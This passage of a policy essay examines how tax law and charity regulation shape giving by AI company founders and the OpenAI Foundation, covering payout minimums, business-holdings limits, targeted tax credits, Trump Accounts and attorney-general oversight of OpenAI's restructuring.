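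A foundation that falls short of its required payout owes a 30% tax on the missing amount for each year or part of a year that it delays. If it still hasn't paid out that amount within 90 days of a notice from the IRS, it owes another 100%. On a $10 million shortfall, that is $3 million a year and then $10 million more, and the foundation still has to make the grants.

### How much of one company a foundation may own

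Congress also wanted to stop owners from keeping control of a company by moving it into a foundation. The IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings* explains that a foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Insiders include major donors, the foundation's managers, their close families and businesses they control. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that owns 2% or less is exempt, whatever its insiders own.

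This can be hard on a founder with a large stake. Someone with 40% of the votes in a small AI company might give half of that stake to a foundation. The founder's remaining 20% would use up the allowance, so the foundation would have to cut its own stake to 2% of the company within five years, though the IRS can allow five more for an unusually large or complex gift. After that, the foundation would owe a tax of 10% of the value of the excess shares, and eventually 200% if it still held them. The limit protects grantees if that one stock falls, but the foundation can keep the sale proceeds invested and pay out only the usual 5%.

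Anthropic's founders can probably avoid the problem if each opens a separate foundation. An average founder's pledge is about 192 million shares, or 1.2% of the roughly 16.6 billion shares that exist or that staff and lenders can still acquire. A single foundation for all seven would hold about 8%, and its insiders would include the LLC whose special share carries 50.1% of the votes. If the IRS counted those votes, the joint foundation would have to sell shares until it held no more than 2%. The founders could argue that the rules normally measure voting power by the right to elect directors, and that a separate trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Moving the shares into a donor-advised fund wouldn't help, because the same limit applies there.

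### Whether the floor is also a ceiling

The National Philanthropic Trust's *2024 Donor-Advised Fund Report* (2024) put private foundations' grants and other spending at $114.11 billion in 2023, or 7.7% of their $1.48 trillion in assets. That figure includes running costs, but it casts doubt on critics' claim that foundations treat 5% as a target and give no more.

Small foundations raise this average. Many have little endowment and pass on what the family gives them each year, so they can pay out a large share of their assets. If foundations holding 80% of all foundation assets paid out 5.5%, the rest would need to pay out only 16.5% to bring the overall rate to 7.7%. In *The Foundation Payout Puzzle* (2001), Akash Deep and Peter Frumkin found that large foundations' payouts had stayed close to 5% for decades, while their investments usually earned more. An AI founder's foundation would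 be among the largest in the country, so their result is a better guide to its likely payout than the national average.

A board that wants its foundation to last forever would choose a payout near 5% even without the legal minimum, since that is roughly what a cautious investor can spend without using up the fund. Payouts close to 5% therefore don't prove that the minimum holds giving down. Large donor-advised fund accounts have no minimum, and their median payout rate is also 5%. Half of them pay out less than a foundation lawfully could, so the minimum probably raises giving by foundations that would otherwise pay out the least. It is harder to tell whether it also lowers giving by foundations that would otherwise have paid 7% or 8%, because donors with these accounts may have copied the 5% habit from foundations.

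Until 2019, another rule discouraged foundations from giving more in a crisis. They paid a 2% tax on investment income, or 1% if they gave more than their recent average. The $1 billion foundation, with $60 million of income and an average payout of 5%, had to pay out $50.6 million to get the lower rate. If it doubled its giving to $100 million for one year, its five-year average rose to 6%, and the payout needed for the lower rate rose to about $60.6 million. If it then went back to giving $50 million, it owed an extra $0.6 million a year in tax for up to five years.

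The economist Eugene Steuerle argued for years that this punished foundations for responding to emergencies. But the penalty in this example is at most $3 million on $50 million of extra giving, so removing it was unlikely to change much. The 2019 reform is also a poor test of the penalty's effect, because the flat rate began in 2020, when foundations were also responding to the pandemic.

A bigger tax on foundations could change where founders put their money. In 2025 the House passed a 10% tax on the investment income of foundations with at least $5 billion in assets, but the Senate dropped it. The tax would have cost an average Anthropic founder's foundation about $1.6 billion when it sold its shares. A donor-advised fund would have avoided both the tax and the payout rule.

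Some foundations have raised their payouts above the legal minimum without a change in the law. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Coffers Are Full as Pressure Mounts to Increase Giving* (2025) reports that the Freedom Together Foundation doubled its payout to 10% in 2025, while the Weissberg Foundation also went to 10% and the MacArthur Foundation to 6%. They were responding partly to federal funding cuts. The Gates Foundation, which plans to close in 2045, approved a $9 billion budget for 2026, nearly 12% of the roughly $77 billion it held at the end of 2024. Foundations held $1.68 trillion by August 2025, so each additional percentage point of payout would add about $17 billion a year. These few examples don't show that most foundation boards would do the same.

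### What Canada and Australia tried

Canada offers a more direct test because it raised the minimum that charities must spend each year. For financial years starting in 2023 or later, the rate on investment assets above C$1 million is 5%, up from 3.5%. A foundation with C$10 million in investment assets must now spend C$485,000 a year instead of C$350,000. The government estimated in its 2021 budget that a higher minimum could bring charities between C$1 billion and C$2 billion more a year.

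A rise in total grants since then wouldn't confirm the estimate, because share prices rose too, and some foundations already paid out more than 5%. Researchers would need to track individual foundations. If the minimum works only as a floor, foundations that used to pay 3.5% should have moved up while those paying 8% stayed where they were. If it also works as a target, some that paid more than 5% should have moved down toward it. The government promised to review the rate after five years, which would be a good time to make this comparison.

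The Canadian rule gives foundations no reason to change causes. A gift to a university counts as much as a gift to a food bank, and a gift to another foundation usually counts too.

Australia requires private ancillary funds, its closest equivalent to private foundations, to distribute at least 5% of their assets a year, and public ones 4%. In 2008 the government suggested 15% for private funds, but settled on 5% after donors and charities objected. In 2025 the Treasury consulted on the rate again and on letting funds meet the minimum over three years instead of every year. The consultation isn't evidence of how funds would respond, but averaging could help foundations that hold AI shares. Suppose a foundation's holding averages $2 billion one year and $800 million the next. Under US rules it would owe 5% of the first year's average in the second year, about $100 million, or 12.5% of what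 it had left. US foundations can already count extra distributions toward later years' minimums, and the Australian proposal would also let them postpone part of a year's payout.

Australia also has a rule that would close the American gap. Its ancillary funds must give to working charities, and transfers to other ancillary funds generally don't count toward the minimum payout.

### The OpenAI foundation

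Private foundations file their tax returns on Form 990-PF. The OpenAI foundation files the ordinary Form 990, and in its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* it declared that it was not a private foundation. It qualified through a public support test, which a charity usually passes if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public, and it reported 86.75%.

That percentage can be high because the test doesn't count the charity's wealth. It compares $7.7 million of gifts with total support of $8.9 million, made up of those gifts and about $1.2 million of interest and similar income. Total support includes interest and dividends, but not the value of the OpenAI shares or gains from selling them. An extra $14.2 million of interest and dividends over the five years would have taken the foundation below a third. A charity can still qualify at 10% if it shows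 other signs of public involvement, but an extra $68 million in total would have taken the foundation below that too. A foundation that sells billions of dollars of shares and keeps the cash in the bank for a few months could earn that much in interest.

The 2024 return covers the year before OpenAI's restructuring, which gave the foundation its present stake. Slashdot reports that the foundation was still not private in the 2025 filing. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. The Chronicle's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) concludes that the 5% payout rule therefore doesn't apply.

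If the rule did apply, the foundation would owe several times the $1 billion that Taylor announced for the year from March 2026.

| Value of the foundation's stake | 5% a year | $1 billion as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $130 billion (October 2025) | $6.5 billion | 0.8% |
| $167 billion (end of 2025, including rights to more shares) | $8.4 billion | 0.6% |
| $220 billion (May 2026) | $11 billion | 0.5% |

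By early December, the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

Comparing one year's grants with a full 5% is a little harsh on a new organization. A private foundation would have until the end of 2027 to pay its minimum for 2026. The law also lets new foundations increase their payments gradually, provided they set aside the rest for specific projects. They must pay out cash equal to at least 20% of the normal minimum for the first year, 40% for the second, 60% for the third and 80% for the fourth. If its stake stayed at $167 billion, the OpenAI foundation would owe about $16.7 billion over four years. It could meet that by paying two thirds of the $25 billion it has already committed to health and AI resilience, but OpenAI declined to tell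 the Chronicle when it would pay that money.

The payments would also require large sales or loans. At the end of 2025, the foundation's stake consisted of $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of share rights, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). One group of critics, the Eyes on OpenAI coalition of more than 60 organizations, is pressing the foundation to sell and diversify anyway in case AI valuations collapse.

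Reclassifying the foundation as private would subject it to a limit on business holdings as well as a payout requirement. Because the foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, it couldn't use the 35% allowance for companies under outside control. It would have to cut its 26% stake by at least six percentage points, worth about $32 billion at the end of 2025. If the IRS measured the foundation's votes by its power to appoint directors, the foundation might have to give up control as well. Anyone who relies on it to restrain the company therefore has reason to be wary of reclassification.

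Congress could apply a payout rule to it without changing its status. Some public charities that exist to support other charities already have to distribute about 3.5% of their assets a year. A rule for every charity above a certain size would also cover Harvard and large hospital groups, whose assets pay for their own work. A narrower rule could cover only charities that mainly make grants and hold more than, say, $1 billion of a single company's shares.

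### Whether to raise the minimum

A higher minimum payout would get money spent sooner, which matters most for urgent needs. Suppose an average Anthropic founder's foundation sells its $16 billion of shares, earns 7% a year on the proceeds and pays out exactly the minimum percentage of its balance at the start of each year.

| Minimum | Grants in the first five years | Grants over 20 years | Left after 20 years |
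|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.2 billion | $19.4 billion | $23.8 billion |
| 7% | $5.6 billion | $22.4 billion | $16.0 billion |
| 10% | $7.5 billion | $24.3 billion | $8.7 billion |

Raising the minimum payout from 5% to 10% adds $3.4 billion in giving over the first five years. From the fifteenth year on, the foundation with the 5% minimum gives more each year because its fund has kept growing.

Supporters of long-lasting foundations value later grants because they could pay for work on problems that nobody has noticed yet. Waiting makes sense if the money grows faster than its usefulness declines. If a safety research grant does 20% less good for each year of delay, a dollar invested at 7% does only about as much good a year later as 86 cents would today. For a university scholarship, the loss from waiting may be close to zero. A single payout rate can't suit both, but taxpayers have already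 paid part of the cost through tax breaks, which is a reason to lean toward spending sooner.

The objection that a 10% minimum payout would force foundations to sell shares is weak for Anthropic's founders. An average founder's foundation would have to sell about 19 million shares in the first year, under 2% of the number Anthropic sold in its offering. Foundations can also borrow, as the Ford Foundation did in 2020 when it sold $1 billion of bonds to increase its grants without selling investments in a falling market. As with donor-advised funds, the objection is stronger when the shares have no public market.

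The limit on how much money a field can use matters more. At the offering price, the founders' $112 billion would produce $5.6 billion a year in payouts under a 5% minimum and $11.2 billion under 10%, while outside funders expect to give AI safety about $1.8 billion in 2026. A foundation could send the rest to poor households or laid-off workers, who can use cash at once. But a founder who cared only about safety would be more likely to move the excess into a donor-advised fund, where it would count toward the minimum. Congress should stop counting those transfers before it considers a higher percentage, although even then a founder could avoid the rule by keeping the shares in a giving company.

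## Rewarding gifts to chosen causes

Neither the ordinary deduction nor a payout rule favors one cause over another. A government that wants donors to prefer one cause can make giving to it cheaper, add public money to private gifts, or set up something donors want to pay into. France, many US states and the US Treasury have each tried at least one of these.

### Credits, deductions and matches

A deduction is worth more to donors with higher tax rates, while a credit takes a set share of the gift off the tax bill. On a $1,000 gift, a deduction saves $350 for a donor who deducts at 35% and $120 for one who deducts at 12%, while a 50% credit saves either donor $500. Most credits are nonrefundable, so they can cut a donor's tax bill to zero but provide no payment beyond that.

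A credit is a kind of rebate that returns money to the donor, while a match sends extra money to the charity. In theory, a 50% credit and a one-to-one match are financially equivalent. With the credit, a donor gives $100 and gets $50 back. With the match, the donor gives $50 and the charity receives another $50. Either way, the charity has $100 and the donor has paid $50.

Donors respond very differently to matches and tax credits. *Impure Impact Giving* (Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2018) studied twelve years of gifts to an Indiana university. Indiana residents could claim a 50% credit throughout, and for 19 months some donors were also offered a one-to-one match. The price elasticity of giving was about 1.2 for the match and 0.2 for the credit. The table applies those figures to a donor who would give $100 without any subsidy.

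| | Charity receives | Donor pays | Subsidy | Extra for charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $100 | $100 | $0 | – |
| 50% credit | $115 | $57.50 | $57.50 | $15 |
| One-to-one match | $230 | $115 | $115 | $130 |

Both results are consistent with donors writing checks of about the same size with or without a subsidy. The charity then receives a match on top of the check, but the donor keeps most of a credit. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm explain the gap by assuming that donors value the size of their own gift as well as what the charity receives. They also point out that donors are better off with a rebate. Laboratory experiments usually find a similar gap, though part of it may come from designs that gave people fewer options under the rebate.

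These were mostly modest gifts from people with a tie to the university. Matching an average Anthropic founder's pledge one-to-one would cost a government $16 billion, so any match for AI fortunes would need a cap.

### The French credits

France gives a 66% tax credit for gifts to most charities and 75% for gifts to groups that feed, house or care for people in hardship. A €1,000 gift costs the donor €250 if it goes to a soup kitchen and €340 if it goes to a museum. But the higher rate covers only the first €2,000 a year, a limit lawmakers recently doubled, and anything above that gets 66%. Someone who gives €1 million to the soup kitchen saves €180 more than someone who gives it to the museum.

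The best evidence on how French donors respond comes from increases in the general credit. Fack and Landais (2010) studied the reforms of 2003 and 2005, which raised the credit from 50% to 66%, cutting the price of giving €1 from €0.50 to €0.34. Households too poor to owe income tax gained nothing. Because French income tax depends on family size, the researchers could compare taxed and untaxed households with similar incomes. They found that giving had a price elasticity of 0.2 to 0.6, and that more generous donors responded more.

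At an elasticity of 0.4, a €100 gift would grow to about €117, while the cost to the state would rise from €50 to €77. Charities would gain €17 for €27 of lost revenue. Fack and Landais also concluded that giving rose by less than the revenue the government gave up, though they note that the credit could still be worthwhile if private money replaced public spending or achieved more than public money would. In a survey experiment with 12,600 people, Cagé, Guillot and Huang found that repealing the French credit would reduce gifts to charity (*Should Charitable and Political Donations Benefit from Similar Tax Treatments?*, 2026).

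None of this measures how much money the extra nine points bring to hardship charities. If donors responded to the lower price as they did to the general credit, gifts within the limit would be 6% to 20% larger. The response could be greater, because donors can switch charities without spending more.

### What US states have tried

More than 30 US states give tax credits for gifts to causes the state chooses. Arizona's credit is the most generous. A single person who gave up to $400 to a qualifying charity in 2018 could take the whole amount off their state tax bill, so the gift cost them nothing.

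Chatterjee, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul*, gave more than 900 Arizona adults $80 each and let them share it with one or two charities from a list. They told some of the participants about the credit and which charities qualified. Those people gave no more in total than the others, but they gave a larger share to the qualifying charities. When people could choose any two charities, that share rose by about 12 percentage points.

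Statewide figures are consistent with this. Between 1998 and 2014, the amount Arizonans claimed under the credit grew 45-fold, while total giving to the state's charities barely changed. Some of that growth probably came from people learning to claim for gifts they already made. In *Do Tax Credits Increase Charitable Giving?*, Teles compared the state's qualifying charities with similar ones elsewhere and found no evidence that the credit had increased their income.

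If total giving doesn't rise, a 100% credit mostly benefits the donor. Suppose someone who used to give $400 to a museum gives it to a food bank instead and claims the credit. The food bank is $400 richer, the museum and the state are each $400 poorer, and the donor has $400 more to spend.

Credits that let each person claim much larger amounts have done better.

| State | Gifts that qualify | Credit rate | Most one person can claim a year | Estimated effect |
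|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Colleges, libraries, food banks and others | 50% | $100 | No detectable change when the state ended the credit |
| Indiana | Colleges and universities | 50% | $200 for a couple | Small; elasticity of 0.2 |
| Arizona | Charities serving poor residents | 100% | $200 in the years Teles studied | No detectable increase |
| North Dakota | Charities' endowments | 40% | $10,000 | Gifts up about 30% |
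| Iowa | Community foundations' endowments | 25% | $75,000 | Gifts up about 125% |

The North Dakota and Michigan results come from *Do tax credits benefit charities?* (Gupta and Spreen, 2023), which argues that the limit on each person's claim matters most. In Michigan, a donor reached the maximum credit of $100 with the first $200 given, so someone already giving a college $5,000 got no credit for giving more. North Dakota, by contrast, gave no credit unless a donor's gifts passed $5,000 in the year, and then covered gifts of up to $25,000.

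The larger effects call for some caution because both studies measured the income of qualifying charities, so they can't show how much of the increase was diverted from other charities in the state. Gupta and Spreen also cite a study of 46 credits in 23 states that found no statistically significant effect on overall giving. Even Iowa's $75,000 is small compared with an AI fortune.

Iowa also caps the credits, which a state agency awards, at $6 million a year, according to the Iowa Department of Revenue. The state therefore knows in advance the most it can lose. At 25%, $6 million of credits covers $24 million of gifts.

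The new federal credit for school scholarships looks more like Arizona's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sagalow (2026) in *New tax credit adds planning strategy for advisors and charitable clients*. The credit covers 100% of cash gifts, up to $1,700 a year, to organizations that pay for schoolchildren's scholarships and other education costs. If five million people used it in full, it would cost the Treasury $8.5 billion a year. It will hardly affect AI founders, who would save $1,700 each and couldn't use it for gifts of shares. States decide whether to take part and which organizations to list, so the same gift can qualify in one state but not in another.

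### Trump Accounts

The US Treasury has had more success attracting billionaires with Trump Accounts than states have had with tax credits. These investment accounts for children, which Congress created in the 2025 tax law, opened in July 2026. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. Families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, and the money stays invested until the child turns 18.

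Charities' gifts to Trump Accounts don't count toward the $5,000 limit, but charities can't pick individual children. According to the Council on Foundations' *Trump Accounts Explainer* (2026), a charity can choose all children, those in certain places, those born in a certain year, or, with approval, a group of at least 5,000 defined by both place and birth year. The U.S. Code requires the Treasury to divide the gift equally among the children in the group. Sponsors of donor-advised funds can contribute too.

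Suppose an Anthropic founder gave 1% of the average pledge, or $160 million. Split among nearly 70 million accounts, the gift would be about $2.30 a child. Split among 5,000 children, it would be $32,000 each. The founder could direct the gift to a town that had lost its main employer, but not specifically to the children whose parents had lost their jobs, and no family could spend the money on rent while a parent looked for work.

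Michael and Susan Dell, whose fortune comes from the computer company Dell, made the first very large pledge, $6.25 billion, in December 2025. It provides $250 each for children aged ten and under in areas with a median income below $150,000. By November 2026, Trump Accounts held more than $9 billion, including over $1 billion from families and friends, according to *Trump Accounts draw more than $1 billion in family contributions* (Ramesh, 2026). Most of the rest probably came from the Dells and the government.

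Elon Musk's promise could be larger. His rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI model Grok, committed one newly issued share to every "currently active" account (SpaceX, 2026), and Musk said he would match it from his own shares. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, valued two shares for each of nearly 70 million accounts at almost $18 billion, or about $255 a child. But the Treasury had created more than 60 million of those accounts automatically, and SpaceX has not said whether accounts that no parent has claimed will count. If they don't, the promise would be worth at most about $2.5 billion.

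Musk would not pay for all of it either. Issuing 70 million shares reduces every existing owner's stake by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, so other shareholders would bear more than half of the company's portion of the gift. Musk's own shares are locked up until June 2027.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the Anthropic co-founder's gift in November without naming the donor or the amount, and it was unclear whether the gift would be cash or shares, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). If the gift counts toward the founder's existing pledge, it may not increase the total given.

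### What made the donors respond

Taxes explain little of this. A donor can usually get the same kind of deduction for a gift to any other public charity, and multibillion-dollar gifts far exceed the yearly limits on deductions.

The convenience of giving shares explains more. On July 2, 2026, two days before the accounts opened, the Treasury began accepting large gifts of listed shares, which it passes on to children as the donor directs (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts*, 2026). Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, promised more than two million shares that month. Rules issued at the end of September settled how the accounts could hold donated shares, and Musk made his promise in October. Lin reports that the rules may help explain the recent wave of share pledges. They can't explain the Dells' pledge, which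 came seven months before the Treasury agreed to accept shares.

Bessent also asked wealthy people to give, launching a "50 State Challenge" in December 2025, and the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio and his wife Barbara were among the first to join, according to Axios' *Another billionaire just announced a donation to "Trump accounts"* (2025). Donors got public thanks that few charities can offer. The Dells announced their gift at the White House and stood beside President Trump when he rang the opening bell for both New York stock exchanges in July, Fortune (2026) reported. In experiments, recognition increases small gifts, and a ceremony with the president may do the same for billionaires' gifts.

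Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, takes a less flattering view of the gifts from Musk and Anthropic, reading them as an attempt to limit public anger over lost jobs and data centers. Companies that sell to the government or need its permission also have reason to please the officials who run the program. The donors give more generous motives. The Dells, for example, wrote that the money could help pay for education, job training or a home. Americans for Tax Reform, a group that supports the accounts, has counted at least 94 donors and states that announced contributions. They are too few and too varied to tell these motives apart.

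The accounts also remove the work of choosing recipients, which slows most large gifts. A donor needs no staff or list of grantees and doesn't have to judge which project is best, because the Treasury can divide any sum equally among the children. Gifts to safety research can't work that way, since somebody has to decide which researchers should get the money.

### A shared fund for alignment research

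The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund, the Alignment Project, that makes those decisions for its donors. The fund launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from a group that included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which took the fund to £27 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million.

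Researchers apply to the project, and experts review their proposals. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also get computing power from Amazon. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries. A company that joins saves the cost of finding and checking projects, and researchers get the usual protection of a pooled fund.

The fund is small, at about $36 million. That is roughly 2% of what outside funders expect to give AI safety in 2026, and an average founder's pledge could pay for it more than 400 times. No one can tell how much the partners would have spent on alignment grants without it. But it shows that AI companies will put money into a public fund for safety research without a special tax break. A US version could match each private dollar with a public one up to a fixed yearly limit.

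A match would reach money that a credit can't. Much of the AI employees' stock will sit in donor-advised funds, whose donors have already taken their deduction, and the OpenAI foundation pays no income tax that a credit could reduce. This and the evidence from Indiana make a match the better tool for these fortunes. Its weakness is that Congress would have to approve the money every year, while a credit continues until Congress repeals it.

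### Designing a credit for safety research

A 50% credit for safety research would be worth most to donors in the year they sell shares. An early employee who sells $9 million of nearly zero-basis stock owes about $1.8 million in federal capital gains tax at 20%, enough to use the credit on $3.6 million of gifts. A founder who sold $4 billion of shares would owe about $800 million and could use the credit on $1.6 billion of gifts, a tenth of the average pledge. A refundable credit would also cover gifts above these limits, but the Treasury would have to pay billionaires whose credits exceeded their tax.

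Congress would have to offer the credit instead of the deduction for these gifts. A Californian founder who sells $1 of zero-basis shares keeps about $0.63. With a 50% credit, giving the shares away leaves the founder $0.13 worse off than selling them. If the founder could also deduct the gift at 35%, giving would leave them $0.22 better off than selling. The credit should also be based on what the charity gets when it sells the shares, because an inflated appraisal of unlisted stock could make giving more profitable than selling even with the credit alone.

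Arizona's system for certifying charities is a starting point. A charity there must register with the state's revenue department and spend at least half of its budget on services to residents who are poor, or are chronically ill or disabled children. Officials can check that from accounts, but not whether a project makes AI systems safer, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has no staff to judge that. A panel of researchers could judge the work while the IRS confirmed that the applicant was a genuine charity. Panel members should take no money from AI developers or from groups seeking certification. Reviewing each organization every three years, instead of each grant, would save time for the reviewers, who are already scarce.

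Work that makes AI more capable would be the hardest to exclude from the credit. It overlaps so much with safety research that almost any developer could describe its work as safety research. Rules that outsiders can check would work better than a test of researchers' intentions. For example, a certified group might have to publish its results unless publication would be dangerous, sell no AI models, and spend at least 80% of the credited money on subjects named in the law. Such rules would exclude some useful work, perhaps including Epoch AI's data.

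The credit should not pay for research inside AI companies, which can already deduct that research as a business cost. Congress could limit the credit to charities where no single AI company's people hold more than a quarter of the board seats. The OpenAI foundation, which shares most of its directors with the company, would not qualify.

Money could still flow back to the donor's company. If an Anthropic founder gave a laboratory $100 million and it spent $40 million on access to Claude, Anthropic would receive that money, and the Treasury would have paid $50 million toward the gift. Banning such purchases would go too far, because researchers need to study the leading models. A 10% limit on spending with the donor's company, with anything above that sold at cost, would be more workable. Donors should also receive the credit only when the money reaches a working charity. Otherwise they could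 claim it for gifts that sit in a donor-advised fund.

A yearly limit on credits, like Iowa's, would suit a field that can't grow quickly. At a 50% rate, $1 billion in credits would cover $2 billion of gifts, more than the $1.8 billion that outside funders expect to give in 2026. Congress could start with a limit of $250 million and raise it as the field trained more people. Without a limit for each donor, one founder could use up the whole amount. A maximum of $25 million in credits per donor would leave room for at least ten donors. It would cover gifts of up to $50 million each, well above what most employees can give, so they would still save tax on each additional dollar they gave.

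### Who controls the list

An administration could use its power to certify recipients to punish or favor groups. A hostile administration could drop groups that criticize its AI policy or have ties to effective altruism, which the Trump White House has already attacked. A friendly one could add its allies. A laboratory dropped from the list might also lose donors, since some see a government list as a sign of quality.

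Congress could reduce the danger by writing the criteria into the law and giving panel members terms longer than a president's. The panel would have to publish its reasons, and a rejected group could appeal to a court. Donors who had promised money over five years could keep the credit for that period even if the panel later dropped the recipient. A new Congress could still change the law.

Donors may also have political aims. Cagé and Guillot found signs that some French charitable giving had political motives from the start. Some safety groups campaign for laws that would slow AI companies down, and others may later campaign against such laws. The credit would be easier to defend if it excluded advocacy, though some donors think advocacy does more for safety than research.

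A list can also favor groups that are already well known. *Who gains from charitable tax credit programs?*, a study of Arizona's credit, concluded that larger, better-known charities benefited most and that small, well-run ones could fall behind. A new safety group with three researchers would struggle to compete with Redwood Research for donors. Congress could reserve part of the yearly limit for groups with small budgets, or certify a pooled fund that makes grants to them.

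### What $1 billion of credits would buy

Suppose donors claim the 50% credit on $2 billion of gifts to safety research in one year.

| Where the $2 billion comes from | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts that donors would have made to safety research anyway | $0.8 billion |
| Gifts that donors move from other charities | $0.7 billion |
| New giving | $0.5 billion |

The credit costs the Treasury $1 billion. Safety research gains $1.2 billion, other charities lose $0.7 billion, and total giving rises by $0.5 billion. Without the credit, the donors would have given $1.5 billion. With it, they give $2 billion and get $1 billion back, so they end up $0.5 billion better off, which is half of what the Treasury spends.

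Whether the credit is a good use of $1 billion depends on what the displaced gifts would have done. If the government instead gave the $1 billion directly to safety researchers, they would get $0.2 billion less than under the credit, but other charities would lose nothing. The credit therefore takes $0.7 billion from other charities to get an extra $0.2 billion for safety. That makes sense only if a dollar does at least 3.5 times as much good in safety research as it would have done elsewhere, which might be true if the money came from a university's sports program but is harder to believe if it came from malaria prevention.

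The real cost could be lower, because the credit replaces a deduction. If the donors could have deducted their original $1.5 billion in full at 35%, the Treasury would save $525 million, and the net cost would be about $475 million. If the donors were mostly founders who had already reached their deduction limits, the Treasury would save almost nothing.

Congress could also cut the cost by giving the credit only on the amount above a donor's average safety giving over the previous three years. If that excluded half of the gifts that would have come anyway, the credit would cost $0.8 billion for the same $0.5 billion of new giving. Donors could get around the rule by giving nothing for three years and then making one large gift. The rule would also save little in the first years after a public offering, since most employees have never made a large gift and nearly all their giving would count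 as an increase.

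## Putting legal conditions on AI companies' charitable shares

A tax credit can encourage gifts only from people who still own their shares. Once a charity owns the shares, state officials can go to court over how it uses them, and can sometimes set conditions in advance. These powers cover the OpenAI foundation's stake, the largest single block of AI money, but almost none of Anthropic's shares.

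### What the law requires of charitable property

A charity's directors must use its property for the purposes in its founding documents. A charity has no owners to pay, and its directors can't switch to another purpose just because they prefer it. If the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can approve a new one close to it, under a doctrine called cy pres.

The people a charity serves are usually too many and too scattered to sue, so the state attorney general acts for them. Attorneys general can demand records, sue directors to recover misspent money and challenge a sale in court. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general represents "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that hold assets in California. OpenAI's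 nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so both states supervise it.

A California case shows how firmly courts apply the rule. Beryl Buck of Marin County died in 1975 and left oil shares worth about $10 million for the needy and other charitable purposes in that county. Four years later Shell bought the oil company, and the gift was worth more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, so the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it spend some in poorer parts of the Bay Area. The attorney general opposed the request. In 1986 the foundation gave up the trust, and the money stayed in Marin.

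An attorney general who thinks a safety laboratory needs money more than a university does therefore cannot redirect the money. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Cancer research, local newspapers and safety testing could all fit that purpose. The law can keep this money away from private investors but gives officials little say over which of these causes receives it.

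### Nonprofit insurers and hospitals that became businesses

Officials have more influence when a nonprofit wants to become a business. From the 1980s onward, many nonprofit US health insurers and hospitals became for-profit businesses or sold themselves to companies. Their value had to stay in charitable use, so it usually went into a new foundation. These conversions have created at least 200 health foundations.

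The best-known California case began in 1993, when Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. It sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public for more than $500 million. Blue Cross at first said it owed the public no payment, because the nonprofit still existed and owned the other shares. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the state department that regulated health plans eventually insisted that the nonprofit's full value go to charity. In 1996 two new foundations received about $3.2 billion, most of it in WellPoint stock.

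The California HealthCare Foundation took the shares, had to sell them over several years, and passed 80% of the proceeds to the second foundation, the California Endowment. While the California HealthCare Foundation still held a large stake, a voting trust limited its influence over the insurer. Both foundations had to work on the health of Californians, which kept the money close to its original purpose.

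The foundations proved fairly independent. The Endowment committed $225 million to help carry out the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, parts of which the insurance industry had fought in Congress. Independence was harder until the foundations sold their WellPoint shares, because a fall in the share price would have shrunk both foundations' assets.

Conditions on a company also need someone to enforce them years later. In 2019 the hospital chain HCA bought Mission Health, a nonprofit hospital system in North Carolina, for about $1.5 billion, and the money went to a new foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust. HCA promised the state's attorney general that it would keep certain services open. In 2023 he sued the company, alleging that it had broken its promises on emergency and cancer care.

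### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed giving the nonprofit shares in the business but ending its control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Both officials could have sued to block the restructuring. A lawsuit would have been expensive for OpenAI because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, was entitled to cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

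The two states announced their terms in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.

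Bonta's terms are set out in a signed agreement (California Attorney General, 2025). The foundation must give his office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and must pay for any experts he hires to review the change. Foundation directors must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The company must also give the foundation reasonable access to its staff, models and research for free. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. A San Francisco court settles disputes between OpenAI and the state.

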